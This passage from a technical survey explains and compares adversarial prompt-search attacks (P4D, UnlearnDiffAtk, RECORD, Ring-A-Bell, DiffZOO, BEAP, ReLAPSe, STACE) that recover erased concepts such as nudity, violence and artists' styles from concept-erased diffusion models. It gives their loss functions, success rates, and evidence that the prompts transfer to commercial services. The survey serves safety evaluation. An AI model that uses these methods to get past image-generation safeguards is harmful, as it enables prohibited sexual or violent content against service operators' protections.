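P4D gets around this by keeping two copies of the prompt. One copy, $e$, is a list of continuous vectors. The other, $\bar{e}$, replaces each vector with the nearest embedding in the vocabulary. At each step, the software calculates the loss $\mathcal{L}$ for the rounded copy but applies the gradient to the continuous one:

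$$e \leftarrow e - \gamma\,\nabla_{\bar{e}}\,\mathcal{L}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the step size. Small updates accumulate in $e$ until one of its vectors gets closer to a different token, and then the rounded prompt changes. The technique comes from PEZ, an earlier method for finding a prompt that matches a given image. UnlearnDiffAtk also takes gradient steps on embeddings and maps the result back to tokens. RECORD instead uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, which it then tests.

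### P4D: agreeing with the original model

ESD trains a model so that its predictions differ from the original model's when the prompt names the concept. P4D, which Chin and colleagues released in September 2023, searches for another prompt that makes the two models' predictions match again.

To recover a French horn, for example, the original model first draws one from a plain prompt $c$. The software encodes the picture as a latent and adds noise to get $z_t$. The original model, with weights $\theta^*$, predicts the noise using the plain prompt, and the erased model, with weights $\theta$, predicts it using a candidate prompt $c'$. The loss is the squared difference between the predictions:

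$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{P4D}} = \lVert \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c', t)\rVert_2^2$$

Both sets of weights stay fixed. If the predictions matched at every step of generation, the erased model would turn the same initial noise into the same picture of a horn. The predictions never match exactly, so P4D also generates test images during the search and keeps the prompt whose image is closest to the original.

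P4D comes in two versions. P4D-N discards the plain prompt and searches for 16 tokens, starting from random ones. P4D-K keeps the plain prompt and inserts a searchable token after every three of its tokens. Chin and colleagues compared each version with random tokens in the same positions and with "soft prompts", which are vectors optimized without rounding. The table gives the percentage of filtered prompts that succeeded against ESD.

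| Concept | Version | Random tokens | Soft prompt | P4D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French horn | New prompt (N) | 0.50 | 25.02 | 62.62 |
| French horn | Inserted tokens (K) | 18.85 | 30.14 | 29.50 |
| Car | New prompt (N) | 4.68 | 33.73 | 40.42 |
| Car | Inserted tokens (K) | 22.71 | 41.54 | 34.87 |
| Nudity | New prompt (N) | 0.95 | 13.32 | 50.65 |
| Nudity | Inserted tokens (K) | 14.13 | 27.68 | 47.19 |

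P4D-N scored 62.62% on French horns against 0.50% for random tokens, but that baseline is weak because 16 random tokens are unlikely to make a model draw a horn. P4D-K's baseline is stronger because its random tokens are inserted into a prompt for a horn, and the search beat it by only about 11 points. The horn prompts also hardly vary. ESD's test set had ten copies of a single prompt with different seeds. Chin and colleagues extended it to 305 by adding more seeds, and their filter kept 200 of those. The result therefore measures how often the search succeeds from different initial noise, and is only weak evidence about different requests for a horn.

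Soft prompts did worse than text prompts in four of the six rows, and much worse for new French horn and nudity prompts. This is odd because every list of real tokens is also a list of vectors, so the best soft prompt can't have a higher loss than the best text prompt. Either the optimizer failed to find the good soft prompts, or a low loss didn't reliably lead to a recognizable image. Rounding may help with both problems, because it keeps the search among embeddings that the text encoder was trained on. An unrestricted vector can fit the noisy latents it was optimized on and still give a poor picture when generation starts from pure noise.

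Embeddings easily beat text in the parachute tests in *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, so text doesn't have a general advantage. The embedding searches in those tests bypassed the text encoder and used many example images, whereas P4D's soft prompts passed through the encoder and aimed at one image each.

P4D's prompts mostly don't make sense as language, but Chin and colleagues acknowledge that they can include words associated with the erased concept, which the erasure may not have covered. In that case, the search has found a kind of paraphrase and surrounded it with meaningless text. An evaluator who wants to know why a prompt works should test those words on their own before attributing the effect to the rest of the prompt.

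#### When switching the protection off helps the search

Negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) steer an unmodified model at run time. Surprisingly, P4D succeeded more often against them when Chin and colleagues switched the steering off for the search and back on for the test than when they left it on throughout. At SLD's strongest setting, this raised P4D-N's success rate on nudity from 25.67% to 40.98%. The rate rose for every combination of model and P4D version they tried, though sometimes by less than a percentage point.

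Pham and colleagues had found the reverse for concept inversion, which worked only when the search included the guidance. P4D may differ because, without the guidance, it searches for unfamiliar text that makes ordinary Stable Diffusion generate the original image, and some of that text falls outside what the safety description covers.

Chin and colleagues call the effect "information obfuscation". In earlier research on image classifiers, a defense seemed strong because it made gradients less useful to the attacker, but a different attack then defeated it. A low success rate for a white-box search may likewise mean that the search had poor gradients to follow. Running the search both with and without the protection is an easy way to check.

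### UnlearnDiffAtk: using the erased model as a classifier

P4D has to run both the original model's denoiser and the erased model's. UnlearnDiffAtk, introduced by Zhang and colleagues in October 2023, searches with only the erased model. It starts from a target image $x$ that shows the erased concept and looks for the prompt that best labels $x$ when the erased model is used as a classifier.

Suppose the possible labels are a new prompt $c'$ and a fixed list of other prompts $c_j$, all equally likely in advance. Bayes' rule gives the probability that $c'$ is the right one:

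$$p(c' \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid c')}{p(x \mid c') + \sum_j p(x \mid c_j)}$$

A diffusion model doesn't report $p(x \mid c)$, the probability of the image given a prompt, but its denoising error can stand in for it. Let $L(c)$ be the average error when the model predicts the noise added to the image with the help of prompt $c$:

$$L(c) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

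The better a prompt describes the image, the smaller the error should be, so the method treats $p(x \mid c)$ as proportional to $e^{-L(c)}$. Substituting this and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{-L(c')}$ gives

$$p(c' \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{L(c')}\sum_j e^{-L(c_j)}}$$

The sum contains only the other prompts, so the search can't change it. The probability is highest when $L(c')$ is lowest, and the whole problem reduces to

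$$\min_{c'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c', t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Zhang and colleagues derive this objective through an upper bound and show that the bound is tight when there are two labels, such as Van Gogh's style and any other style.

UnlearnDiffAtk uses the same formula as concept inversion but searches for tokens instead of a free vector. Each search uses a single target image and adds a few tokens before the original prompt, three for styles and objects and five for nudity and other harmful content. The original wording stays, so a prompt for an erased style or object still includes a term such as "Van Gogh" or "church."

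The target images in the main experiments came from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, but an attacker can get them elsewhere. With targets from Stable Diffusion 2.1, the attack's success rate against ESD stayed at 60% for churches and rose from 32% to 34% for Van Gogh's style.

The next table gives the percentage of prompts that succeeded against ESD, with 50 prompts per concept. A Van Gogh prompt counted as a success only if the classifier ranked his style first.

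| Concept | No attack | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 2 | 30 | 32 |
| Church | 14 | 56 | 60 |
| Parachute | 4 | 48 | 54 |

P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk both did far better than no attack, but the table doesn't establish which is stronger. Out of 50 prompts, they differed by one for Van Gogh, two for churches and three for parachutes. Against the UCE model, P4D did better on Van Gogh's style, succeeding with 98% of prompts compared with 94% for UnlearnDiffAtk.

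UnlearnDiffAtk is faster than P4D, taking 26.29 minutes per nudity prompt on one GPU compared with 34.70. For the full set of 142 prompts, that is about 62 hours compared with 82. Both are slower than concept inversion, which needs only one run per concept.

In the same experiments, a Forget-Me-Not model with churches erased generated a recognizable church for 52% of prompts with no attack and 96% with UnlearnDiffAtk. The damaged Forget-Me-Not model that Pham and colleagues tested never generated one, so conclusions about how well Forget-Me-Not erases churches would depend on which model was tested.

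#### How much the objective matters

Chin and colleagues had already tested an objective very similar to UnlearnDiffAtk's. One of their baselines adapted PEZ to find text that helps the erased model predict the noise added to a target image. On nudity prompts for ESD, it succeeded 26.59% of the time, about half as often as either version of P4D. They took this as evidence that using information from both the original and erased models makes the search more effective. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, however, UnlearnDiffAtk did better than P4D on nudity without using the original model.

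The papers disagree about the value of the original model partly because their attacks also differ in other ways, including the prompts, the number of steps and whether the original wording stays in. The position of the new tokens matters too. When Zhang and colleagues moved UnlearnDiffAtk's tokens from the front of the prompt to the end, success fell from 76.05% to 66.90%, a larger gap than that between the two attacks. Spreading them evenly through the prompt gave 73.94%. Comparing complete attacks can't show which loss is better unless the rest of the search is the same.

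### RECORD: changing one token at a time

Beerens, Richardson and colleagues introduced RECORD in *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. Its main innovation is to search by coordinate descent, working through the prompt one position at a time. P4D can instead update all its vectors at once and then round them all, so several tokens may change together in ways not reflected in the gradient.

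The gradient tells the search roughly what a replacement would do. If position $i$ holds a token with embedding $e_i$, and $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss there, then swapping in a token with embedding $v$ should change the loss by about

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx g_i^\top (v - e_i)$$

This takes almost no compute for all 49,000 tokens, but it is unreliable because gradients describe small changes and swapping one token for another is a large change. RECORD therefore uses the gradient only to choose a shortlist. It then calculates the actual loss for each shortlisted token and swaps in the best one if it improves the prompt. To get a steadier gradient, it averages over randomly sampled tokens instead of using only the one currently in that position.

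Beerens and colleagues tested the attacks on Van Gogh's style and generated ten images from each prompt they found. Against ESD, RECORD succeeded 64.0% of the time, P4D 6.6% and UnlearnDiffAtk 5.4%. In the abstract, which they rewrote for the May 2025 version, they state that earlier attacks work only in the "highly restrictive scenario" of prompts tailored to a fixed seed. They report that RECORD's advantage is up to 17.8 times when the seed varies.

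Part of RECORD's success comes from its long prompts, which have 64 tokens in the main results. With shorter prompts, its success rate against ESD fell to 40.0% and then to 26.2%. Sixty-four tokens hold about 1,000 bits, which is less than a tenth of what a learned vector holds but enough for a fairly detailed description. They can also include the names of places, subjects and other painters associated with Van Gogh. Success with a prompt this long is therefore weaker evidence that the concept is intact than success with three added tokens, especially without a control model that never learned the style.

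### One seed or many

Two years earlier, on the same style and the same erasure method, P4D had scored 30% and UnlearnDiffAtk 32%. An obvious explanation for the drop to around 6% is that each prompt was tuned to one seed. Both attacks run each prompt with its seed from the test set, and P4D chooses among its candidates based on images made with fixed seeds.

Selection of this kind can produce a high success rate by luck. Suppose a search generates 60 candidate prompts, and each has a 2% chance of producing Van Gogh's style with any given seed. If the search always picked out a working candidate when there was one, its success rate with the chosen seed would be about 70% ($1 - 0.98^{60}$). With new seeds, the winning prompts would work 2% of the time.

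The seed check by Chin and colleagues conflicts with the broad claim in the RECORD abstract. Their successful P4D-N prompts for nudity worked on an average of 7.4 of ten new seeds against ESD, with a standard deviation of 2.8, so some prompts depended much more on the seed than others. If the prompts that failed in the original test never work with any seed, a success rate of 50.65% would fall to about 38% of images, which is a real drop but much smaller than one from 30% to 6.6%.

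The test covers only P4D's prompts for nudity. A style might be more sensitive to the seed, since the same words can produce recognizable brushwork in one composition and something like a photograph in another. But if P4D's prompts for Van Gogh kept working as often as those for nudity, its 30% success rate would fall to about 22%, and something else would have to explain the rest of the difference.

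There are several possible explanations. Beerens and colleagues based their comparison on 64-token prompts, whereas UnlearnDiffAtk's earlier score came from adding three tokens before a complete request for a Van Gogh. An attack designed to adjust a good starting point may do badly when it has to find most of the prompt itself. Long prompts can also be harder to optimize by rounding. When Zhang and colleagues tested three to nine added tokens on nudity, the success rate peaked at 76.05% with five, then varied between 71% and 75%. They suggest that too many tokens hinder optimization. But longer prompts don't always do worse, since P4D-N scored 59.00% with 32 tokens and 50.65% with 16.

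The searches also started from different points than in the earlier papers and used a different classifier. A stricter classifier could produce much of the drop even if the images were the same. P4D's success rate rises from 30% to 78% if Van Gogh only has to be among the classifier's top three choices.

The RECORD comparison is good evidence that RECORD finds prompts that work across many seeds, and that the older attacks do badly under the same conditions. It doesn't show how much of their earlier success came from a lucky seed. To measure that, an evaluator would run each attack's finished prompts twice through the same model and classifier, once with the seed used in the search and once with a fresh set. The unattacked prompts need the same number of seeds.

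Which of the two rates matters depends on the attacker. Someone who has downloaded the weights can fix the seed, so the prompt only has to work with one. Someone who posts a prompt for others to paste into a hosted service usually can't control the seed, so the prompt has to work with most seeds.

### White-box searches in 2026

Evaluators still rely heavily on search methods from 2023. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (October 2026) cites only work from 2023 and 2024 for white-box attacks on erased models. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* runs UnlearnDiffAtk with the original 50 timesteps and 40 iterations. A fixed budget makes results easier to compare across papers, but an erasure method that withstands 40 iterations might fail at 400.

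Newer erasure methods resist these searches better. *BARRIER* (2026), which also introduces an erasure method, tested UnlearnDiffAtk on models with nudity erased. The attack succeeded 43.15% of the time against ESD, 4.21% against STEREO and 3.40% against AdvUnlearn. Concept inversion also succeeded 4.21% of the time against STEREO, but 66.31% against AdvUnlearn. AdvUnlearn's low score against a text search mostly shows that its training worked against the kind of attack it was trained to resist.

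UnlearnDiffAtk is also poorly suited to Flux models. Jiang found that it could fail or produce low-quality images on them when the erased concept was broad or abstract.

An adaptive attack can avoid such mismatches by searching against the exact system under test. *DSS* (2026) describes one for its own defense, which corrects an unmodified generator at run time. The search borrows UnlearnDiffAtk's framework but generates an image with the complete protected system, $G^{\text{DSS}}$, and scores it with a concept detector $D_c$. Its main loss for a prompt $p$ is

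$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tar}}(p) = -D_c\left(G^{\text{DSS}}(p)\right)$$

Additional terms target specific parts of the defense. This objective measures the finished image, whereas P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk measure predictions only indirectly related to it. It also rewards any image that fools the detector, so a different judge has to confirm the successes.

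## Attacks that need no access to the erased model's weights

P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk and RECORD run the erased model's denoiser and calculate gradients through it, which a hosted service doesn't allow. An attacker without the weights can still use the text encoder, if the service builds on a public one such as CLIP, and the images that the service returns. The attacker can score those images with a detector to see whether a change of wording helped.

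### Ring-A-Bell: adding a concept to an embedding

*Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable Are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, released in October 2023, describes an attack that needs only a text encoder. Hsu, Tsai and colleagues prepare each prompt offline and use the erased model only to test the result. They reason that erasure may cut the links between a concept and its usual words while leaving less obvious links intact.

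The attack starts with pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept. For Van Gogh's style, ChatGPT writes descriptions of landscapes, and each appears once with the style named and once without. If $f$ is the text encoder, $P_i^{+}$ the version with the concept and $P_i^{-}$ the version without it, the concept vector is

$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f(P_i^{+}) - f(P_i^{-})\right]$$

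The subtraction removes most of what the two versions share, and averaging over $N$ pairs reduces the influence of any single landscape. The attacker then adds the vector to the embedding of a chosen prompt $P$:

$$\tilde{e} = f(P) + \eta\,\hat{c}$$

The number $\eta$ sets how strongly the concept is mixed in. The result, $\tilde{e}$, is only a target embedding, so the last step looks for real text that comes close to it:

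$$\min_{\hat{P} \in S^K} \lVert f(\hat{P}) - \tilde{e}\rVert_2^2$$

Here $S$ is the vocabulary and $K$ is the number of tokens in the new prompt $\hat{P}$. The search uses a genetic algorithm, which starts from random prompts, keeps those closest to the target, and makes new ones by combining the kept prompts and changing tokens at random.

As an invented example, suppose an embedding has only two coordinates, the first depending mostly on the subject and the second mostly on the style. Adding Van Gogh's name to a description of a field moves its embedding from (3.0, 0.5) to (3.2, 2.5), and adding it to a description of a village moves that embedding from (1.0, 1.0) to (0.8, 3.0). The differences are (0.2, 2.0) and (−0.2, 2.0), which average to (0, 2) because the changes in subject cancel out. To add the style to a bridge at (2.0, 0.5) with $\eta = 1.5$, the attacker aims for (2.0, 3.5).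 The squared distance from this target is 0.10 for a string of tokens at (2.1, 3.2) and 6.25 for one at (2.0, 1.0), so the search selects the first.

A small distance means only that the encoder represents the new prompt much like the target. The attacker still has to find out whether the erased denoiser generates the style from that prompt.

### What Ring-A-Bell recovers

Hsu and colleagues tested 95 nudity prompts and 250 violence prompts from I2P, generating one image per prompt. The table gives the success rates in percent. In the pooled columns, the attack had three tries at each prompt, one per configuration, and a prompt counts as a success if any of them worked.

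| Model | Nudity: no attack | Nudity: Ring-A-Bell | Nudity: pooled | Violence: no attack | Violence: Ring-A-Bell | Violence: pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.63 | 93.68 | 97.89 | 60.4 | 96.4 | 99.6 |
| ESD | 12.63 | 35.79 | 55.79 | 42.4 | 54.0 | 86.0 |
| Negative prompt | 4.21 | 34.74 | 49.47 | 28.0 | 80.0 | 94.8 |
| SLD (strongest) | 2.11 | 42.11 | 57.89 | 16.0 | 19.2 | 40.4 |

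Ring-A-Bell greatly raised the rates even on the original model (first row), which has no erasure to get around, so much of its effect comes from making the prompts more explicit. With ordinary prompts, ESD's nudity rate was 24% of the original model's. Under attack, that ratio rose to 38%, which suggests that the attack weakened the erasure. For violence, the same ratio fell from 70% to 56%, so ESD blocked a larger share of the violent images under attack than with ordinary prompts, even though it also produced them more often.

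Hsu and colleagues conclude that more prompt pairs strengthen the attack, but their results don't show a steady gain. Against ESD, the nudity rate was 25.26% with 10 pairs, 24.21% with 30 and 35.79% with 50. The violence rate rose from 57.2% with 10 pairs to 66.0% with 20, then fell to 54.0% with 30. The two smaller sets for violence dealt only with blood, which the Q16 detector picks up easily, while the set of 30 also covered firearms and robbery. The content of the pairs may therefore matter more than their number.

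The token search method also matters. Hsu and colleagues replaced the genetic algorithm with PEZ, the gradient-based technique that P4D builds on, while keeping the same kind of target. The nudity rate against ESD fell to 11.58%, slightly below the rate with no attack.

*Ring-A-Bell* shows sample images for Van Gogh's style and for cars but gives no success rates. Yook, Jhun and colleagues (2025), in *ZIUM*, later ran Ring-A-Bell on ESD models with 50 prompts per concept. It succeeded 0% of the time for Van Gogh's style, 2% for churches and 6% for parachutes. With no attack, the rates were 2%, 14% and 4%, so the original prompts worked better than the attack for churches.

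The choice of $\eta$ may explain part of the failure on style. Hsu and colleagues used 0.9 for Van Gogh. At a value near 1, the target lies close to the embedding of an ordinary request that names him, and ESD is trained to block such requests. The attack can then succeed only if the tokens it finds differ from his name in a way the erasure did not cover.

*Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result, with Ring-A-Bell recovering Van Gogh's style from an ESD model in 56% of images. That test used a vision-language model to judge the images, whereas Yook and colleagues used a style classifier, and its ESD training was relatively light. Ring-A-Bell is still a common test for new erasure methods, as in *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (October 2026). A low recovery rate is weak evidence that a style or object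 has been erased unless the evaluator has shown that the attack works on a comparable model.

### Generators with a different text encoder

Hsu and colleagues call Ring-A-Bell "model-agnostic" because it doesn't use the denoiser, but it measures every distance with one encoder, CLIP. If the generator uses a different encoder, a prompt that is close to the target in CLIP may not be close to it in the generator's encoder. In *DiffZOO*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2024) argue that such attacks aren't strictly black-box when the generator uses CLIP, and become transfer attacks when it doesn't.

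AdvUnlearn retrains the CLIP encoder, so the encoder no longer maps tokens to the embeddings that Ring-A-Bell relies on. In tests by Yook and colleagues, Ring-A-Bell never recovered Van Gogh's style, churches or parachutes from AdvUnlearn models. The nudity rate was 2.8% with Ring-A-Bell and 21.1% with no attack.

A different encoder doesn't always stop the attack, though. *TEA* reports tests on FLUX.1-dev, a generator that uses CLIP for a summary of the prompt and T5, a language-only encoder, for the individual tokens. Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts succeeded 72.15% of the time before erasure and 48.10% after *TEA*'s own method had replaced both encoders. The prompts may have worked through the CLIP summary, or they may have contained recognizable words related to the concept, which any encoder could interpret. Running the same prompts on a generator without CLIP would help separate these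 explanations.

### Searching with the returned images

An attacker who scores the returned images doesn't need to know the encoder, but has to choose the score carefully. SneakyPrompt, an attack designed for safety filters, counts any image that passes the filter as a success. An erased model often returns a harmless image, which passes, so the search can stop without recovering the erased concept. Hsu and colleagues found that SneakyPrompt succeeded against ESD 12.63% of the time for nudity, the same rate as with no attack.

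DiffZOO, the attack by Dang and colleagues, instead scores images with a detector for the erased concept. A language model suggests substitutes for each word in a prompt. The attack gives every word a probability of replacement and every substitute a probability of selection, then samples prompts accordingly. Because it has no gradients, it estimates how each probability $z$ affects the loss by nudging it up and down:

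$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z} \approx \frac{\mathcal{L}(z+\delta) - \mathcal{L}(z-\delta)}{2\delta}$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the detector finds the concept in the image. The nudges $\delta$ are around 0.00001, too small to have much effect on which words the attack samples, so the estimates must be very noisy.

The results also suggest that the estimated gradients account for only a small part of DiffZOO's success. Dang and colleagues compared DiffZOO with a simpler version that samples the same number of candidate prompts but chooses the substitutes at random. The table gives average success rates over six protected models, including ESD and three strengths of SLD, with 100 prompts per concept.

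| Attack | Nudity (%) | Violence (%) | Hours, nudity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.33 | 5.67 | – |
| Ring-A-Bell | 42.67 | 23.17 | 24.2 |
| Random substitutes | 49.83 | 80.13 | 2.2 |
| DiffZOO | 58.33 | 93.33 | 40.3 |

Random substitution beat Ring-A-Bell on both concepts in less than a tenth of the time, but it had many more chances because it could try up to 48 prompts for each original. DiffZOO scored 8.5 points higher than random substitution on nudity but took about 18 times as long. The same kind of detector guided the search and evaluated the final images. This is a particular concern for violence because Q16 gives false alarms.

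*Erased but Exploitable* avoids that weakness by using one detector for the search and another for the final score. Its attack, BEAP, uses a language model to rewrite a prompt and a program to score the resulting images for the presence of the erased concept, match to the original request and visual quality. The language model receives these scores and writes ten new prompts per round, for at most ten rounds. BEAP also gives the language model a list of suggested words. To find them, it calculates a concept vector like Ring-A-Bell's and selects the dictionary words closest to that vector, using an encoder obtained separately from the generator.

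*Erased but Exploitable* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) reports that BEAP had an average success rate of 97.8% across 200 nudity prompts and five erasure methods, compared with 56.2% for UnlearnDiffAtk. BEAP used about 32 images per prompt on average. Removing the concept vector lowered its success rate only to 94.6%. When success also required the image to match the request well and be of good quality, BEAP's average fell to 53.2% and UnlearnDiffAtk's to 18.8%. Ring-A-Bell scored zero against all five methods on this stricter test.

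An attack without gradients can evidently do better than one with them, but BEAP's lead probably comes partly from being able to try up to 100 paraphrases. Komaei Koma and colleagues compare BEAP with and without the concept vector. They don't compare it to an attack that tries 100 paraphrases written without feedback, which would show how much the scores helped.

In another test, Receler reduced the rate at which golf balls appeared to 0% on 50 prompts that named them. Ring-A-Bell raised it to 8% and BEAP to 92%, with successful searches using about 50 images each. The erasure clearly didn't hold against a persistent user, but it is harder to say whether the model had retained the concept of a golf ball. A search that rewards resemblance can gradually build a small white ball with dimples from a description, much as a model might build Mario from a description of his clothes.

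Hsu and colleagues and Dang and colleagues also obtained prohibited images from commercial services, so the risk isn't limited to models that people download.

### ReLAPSe: training a model to write the prompts

DiffZOO and BEAP start from scratch for every prompt. *ReLAPSe* (Kolton, Marzol and colleagues, released in February 2026) can instead train one language model to rewrite many different requests. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well.

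The reward doesn't come from generated images. The attacker takes a reference image of the erased concept, such as a church, and adds noise to its latent. The erased model then predicts the noise twice, once with an empty prompt and once with the candidate prompt $y$. The reward is the amount by which $y$ reduces the error, averaged over $K = 12$ timesteps:

$$R(y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_{t_k}, t_k)\rVert_2^2 - \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_{t_k}, y, t_k)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

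The language model, which has 7 billion parameters, writes eight candidates at a time. Training compares each candidate's reward $R_i$ with those of the other candidates in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\ldots,R_8)}{\text{std}(R_1,\ldots,R_8)}$$

It then makes prompts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and prompts with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If all eight candidates are scored on the same noisy latents, the error for the empty prompt is the same for each and drops out when the mean is subtracted. In that case, ReLAPSe searches for the same kind of prompt as UnlearnDiffAtk, one that helps the erased model predict the noise in a picture of the concept, but it needs only the size of the error, not its gradient.

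This means ReLAPSe needs less access than a white-box attack but more than a black-box one. The attacker must be able to feed chosen latents into the denoiser and read its predictions. A service that returns only finished images allows neither, so in practice the attacker needs a downloadable model.

Kolton and colleagues tested two versions. The single-target version trains separately for each reference image, for up to 1,000 steps, and stops early if it succeeds. The shared version trains one language model on all the targets for a concept and can then write prompts without further search. The table gives success rates in percent. The figures for no attack and UnlearnDiffAtk come from Yook and colleagues.

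| Attack | Van Gogh, ESD | Church, ESD | Parachute, ESD | Van Gogh, AdvUnlearn | Church, AdvUnlearn | Parachute, AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 14 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 36 | 66 | 48 | 0 | 8 | 12 |
| ReLAPSe, shared | 34 | 84 | 94 | 64 | 100 | 98 |
| ReLAPSe, single-target | 44 | 96 | 98 | 74 | 92 | 94 |

The most striking results are for AdvUnlearn, whose training included attacks similar to UnlearnDiffAtk. UnlearnDiffAtk barely worked on these models, yet ReLAPSe recovered churches and parachutes almost every time. UnlearnDiffAtk adds a few tokens to a fixed request, while ReLAPSe can rewrite the whole request in fluent English. In the paper's parachute example, the new prompt still names the parachute and mainly adds details of the scene. Some of ReLAPSe's success may therefore come from the weakness to ordinary rewording that earlier tests found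 in both erasure methods.

ReLAPSe's scoring is generous because the method samples several prompts per target and counts a success if any of them works. The shared version's success rates also come from the dataset it trained on. They show that one language model can handle many targets for the same concept, but they don't measure how well it would handle new targets.

The training requires a lot of computation. Scoring one group of candidates takes about 100 runs of the denoiser, roughly as many as generating one image with guidance, so a full search of 1,000 steps would need about as much denoising as generating 1,000 images. That is ten times BEAP's limit, and it doesn't include the updates to the language model. The shared version trained for 25 to 50 epochs, and all experiments ran on a single A100 graphics processor. Kolton and colleagues describe this initial training time as the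 shared version's main limitation. This much training is easier to justify for an evaluator with many prompts to test than for someone who wants a single image.

### Agents that choose the attack

STACE, which Xue, Chen and colleagues introduced in July 2026, automates the choice of attack as well as the wording. One language-model agent uses summaries of published research to propose a way to test the erased model, and another criticizes the proposal. Other agents write and run the code, evaluate the images and pass the lessons on to the next round. The agents work with the model's files, so STACE can do more than a user of a hosted service could.

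The researchers tested STACE and five other attacks on ESD models, with 100 images per concept. STACE recovered the concept in 51.1% of images on average, compared with 45.9% for Ring-A-Bell and 12.6% for prompts that GPT-5 wrote without feedback. For Van Gogh's style, the three rates were 90%, 56% and 0%. But no attack was best for every concept, and Ring-A-Bell did better than STACE on dogs (90% against 60%) and violence (54% against 20%).

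Xue and colleagues also varied the length of the erasure training and the model being erased. After 200 epochs of ESD training, 68% of STACE's proposed tests produced the concept in at least one of ten images. This fell to 39% after 500 epochs. On SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, the figure was 32.5% after 200 epochs. A success rate measured on a lightly erased model can therefore greatly overstate the attack's success against a more thorough erasure by the same method.

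All these attacks require the attacker to know which concept to recover, because the attacker must write prompt pairs, choose reference images or set up a detector for it. The operator of a hosted service may not disclose what it has erased. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* introduces a way to identify erased concepts within seconds, but it works by comparing the erased model's weights with the original's. An attacker who can only submit prompts would first have to guess the concept and test the guess with ordinary prompts.

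## Do recovery prompts work on other erased models?

An attacker without access to an erased model's weights may be able to search on a different model. For example, they could run P4D or UnlearnDiffAtk on a downloaded model and paste the resulting prompt into a hosted service. An attack transfers if it also works on a model that wasn't used in the search.

Testing whether recovery prompts transfer can also help explain why they work. A prompt that exploits a quirk in one erased model's weights should fail on a model erased by a different method. If it works on both, the two methods may have left intact the same way of producing the concept. But the prompt may simply be strong enough to bring out the concept in almost any version of the generator, so its success rate on the original model matters too.

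### From one erasure method to another

Chin and colleagues used P4D to find nudity prompts for each of four protected models: ESD, a model with a negative prompt, and Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) at its two highest settings, Strong and Max. They then tried each model's successful prompts on the other three and on the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives the success rates in percent for P4D-N, the version that builds a prompt from scratch.

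| Tested on | Found on ESD | Found on SLD-Max | Found on SLD-Strong | Found on negative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 100 | 17.78 | 19.30 | 41.27 |
| SLD-Max | 94.90 | 100 | 71.93 | 71.43 |
| SLD-Strong | 96.94 | 83.33 | 100 | 71.43 |
| Negative prompt | 62.24 | 31.11 | 17.54 | 100 |
| Original model | 81.12 | 55.56 | 47.37 | 90.48 |

Prompts found on ESD nearly always worked on SLD-Max, but prompts found on SLD-Max seldom worked on ESD. P4D-K, which inserts tokens into the original request, showed the same asymmetry, with 91.06% of prompts transferring from ESD to SLD-Max and 32.56% from SLD-Max to ESD.

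Part of the asymmetry probably comes from the starting prompts. After Chin and colleagues removed the prompts that already worked on each protected model, 361 remained for ESD and 204 for SLD-Max, so at least 157 of ESD's prompts must have produced nudity on SLD-Max before any attack. Both versions of P4D take their target images from these prompts, so some of the apparent transfer from ESD to SLD-Max may have needed no attack. The transfer rate of the unmodified prompts would be a fairer baseline than zero.

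The search on ESD also differed from the SLD searches in that it had to find prompts that could get past changed weights. Nothing favored such prompts in the SLD searches, because Chin and colleagues ran those searches with the steering off, which left ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.4.

A third possibility is that prompts strong enough to work on a hard target also work on easier ones. Prompts found on ESD did work more often on the original model than prompts found on SLD did. But if strength were the whole explanation, the original model should have been the easiest target. The ESD prompts succeeded on it 81.12% of the time, less often than on SLD-Max, even though SLD-Max is the same model with an added term that pushes images away from nudity. That term may act unpredictably on the meaningless text that P4D-N produces, or the detector may make more mistakes on the resulting images.

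Chin and colleagues also pooled the P4D-N prompts from all four models, removed repeats, and found that 37.28% of the remaining 405 beat every safeguard. This figure would have been lower if a smaller share of the prompts had come from ESD. The percentages in the table imply that 196 of the prompts came from ESD, 90 from SLD-Max, 57 from SLD-Strong and 63 from the negative prompt, with one repeat. Of the 151 prompts that beat every safeguard, at least 99 must have come from ESD, because too few of the others worked on both ESD and the negative prompt.

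The P4D-K prompts that bypassed all four safeguards also worked on some other generators, succeeding 56.14% of the time on SDXL, 30.70% on Midjourney and 8.77% on DALL·E 3. SDXL has no concepts erased, so its rate measures how well the prompts carry over to a new generator, not whether erasure failed.

### From one version of Stable Diffusion to another

Chin and colleagues built their negative-prompt model on Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the other three on version 1.4. Transferring prompts to it from the others therefore changed the base model as well as the safeguard, which may be why even the ESD prompts worked less well there.

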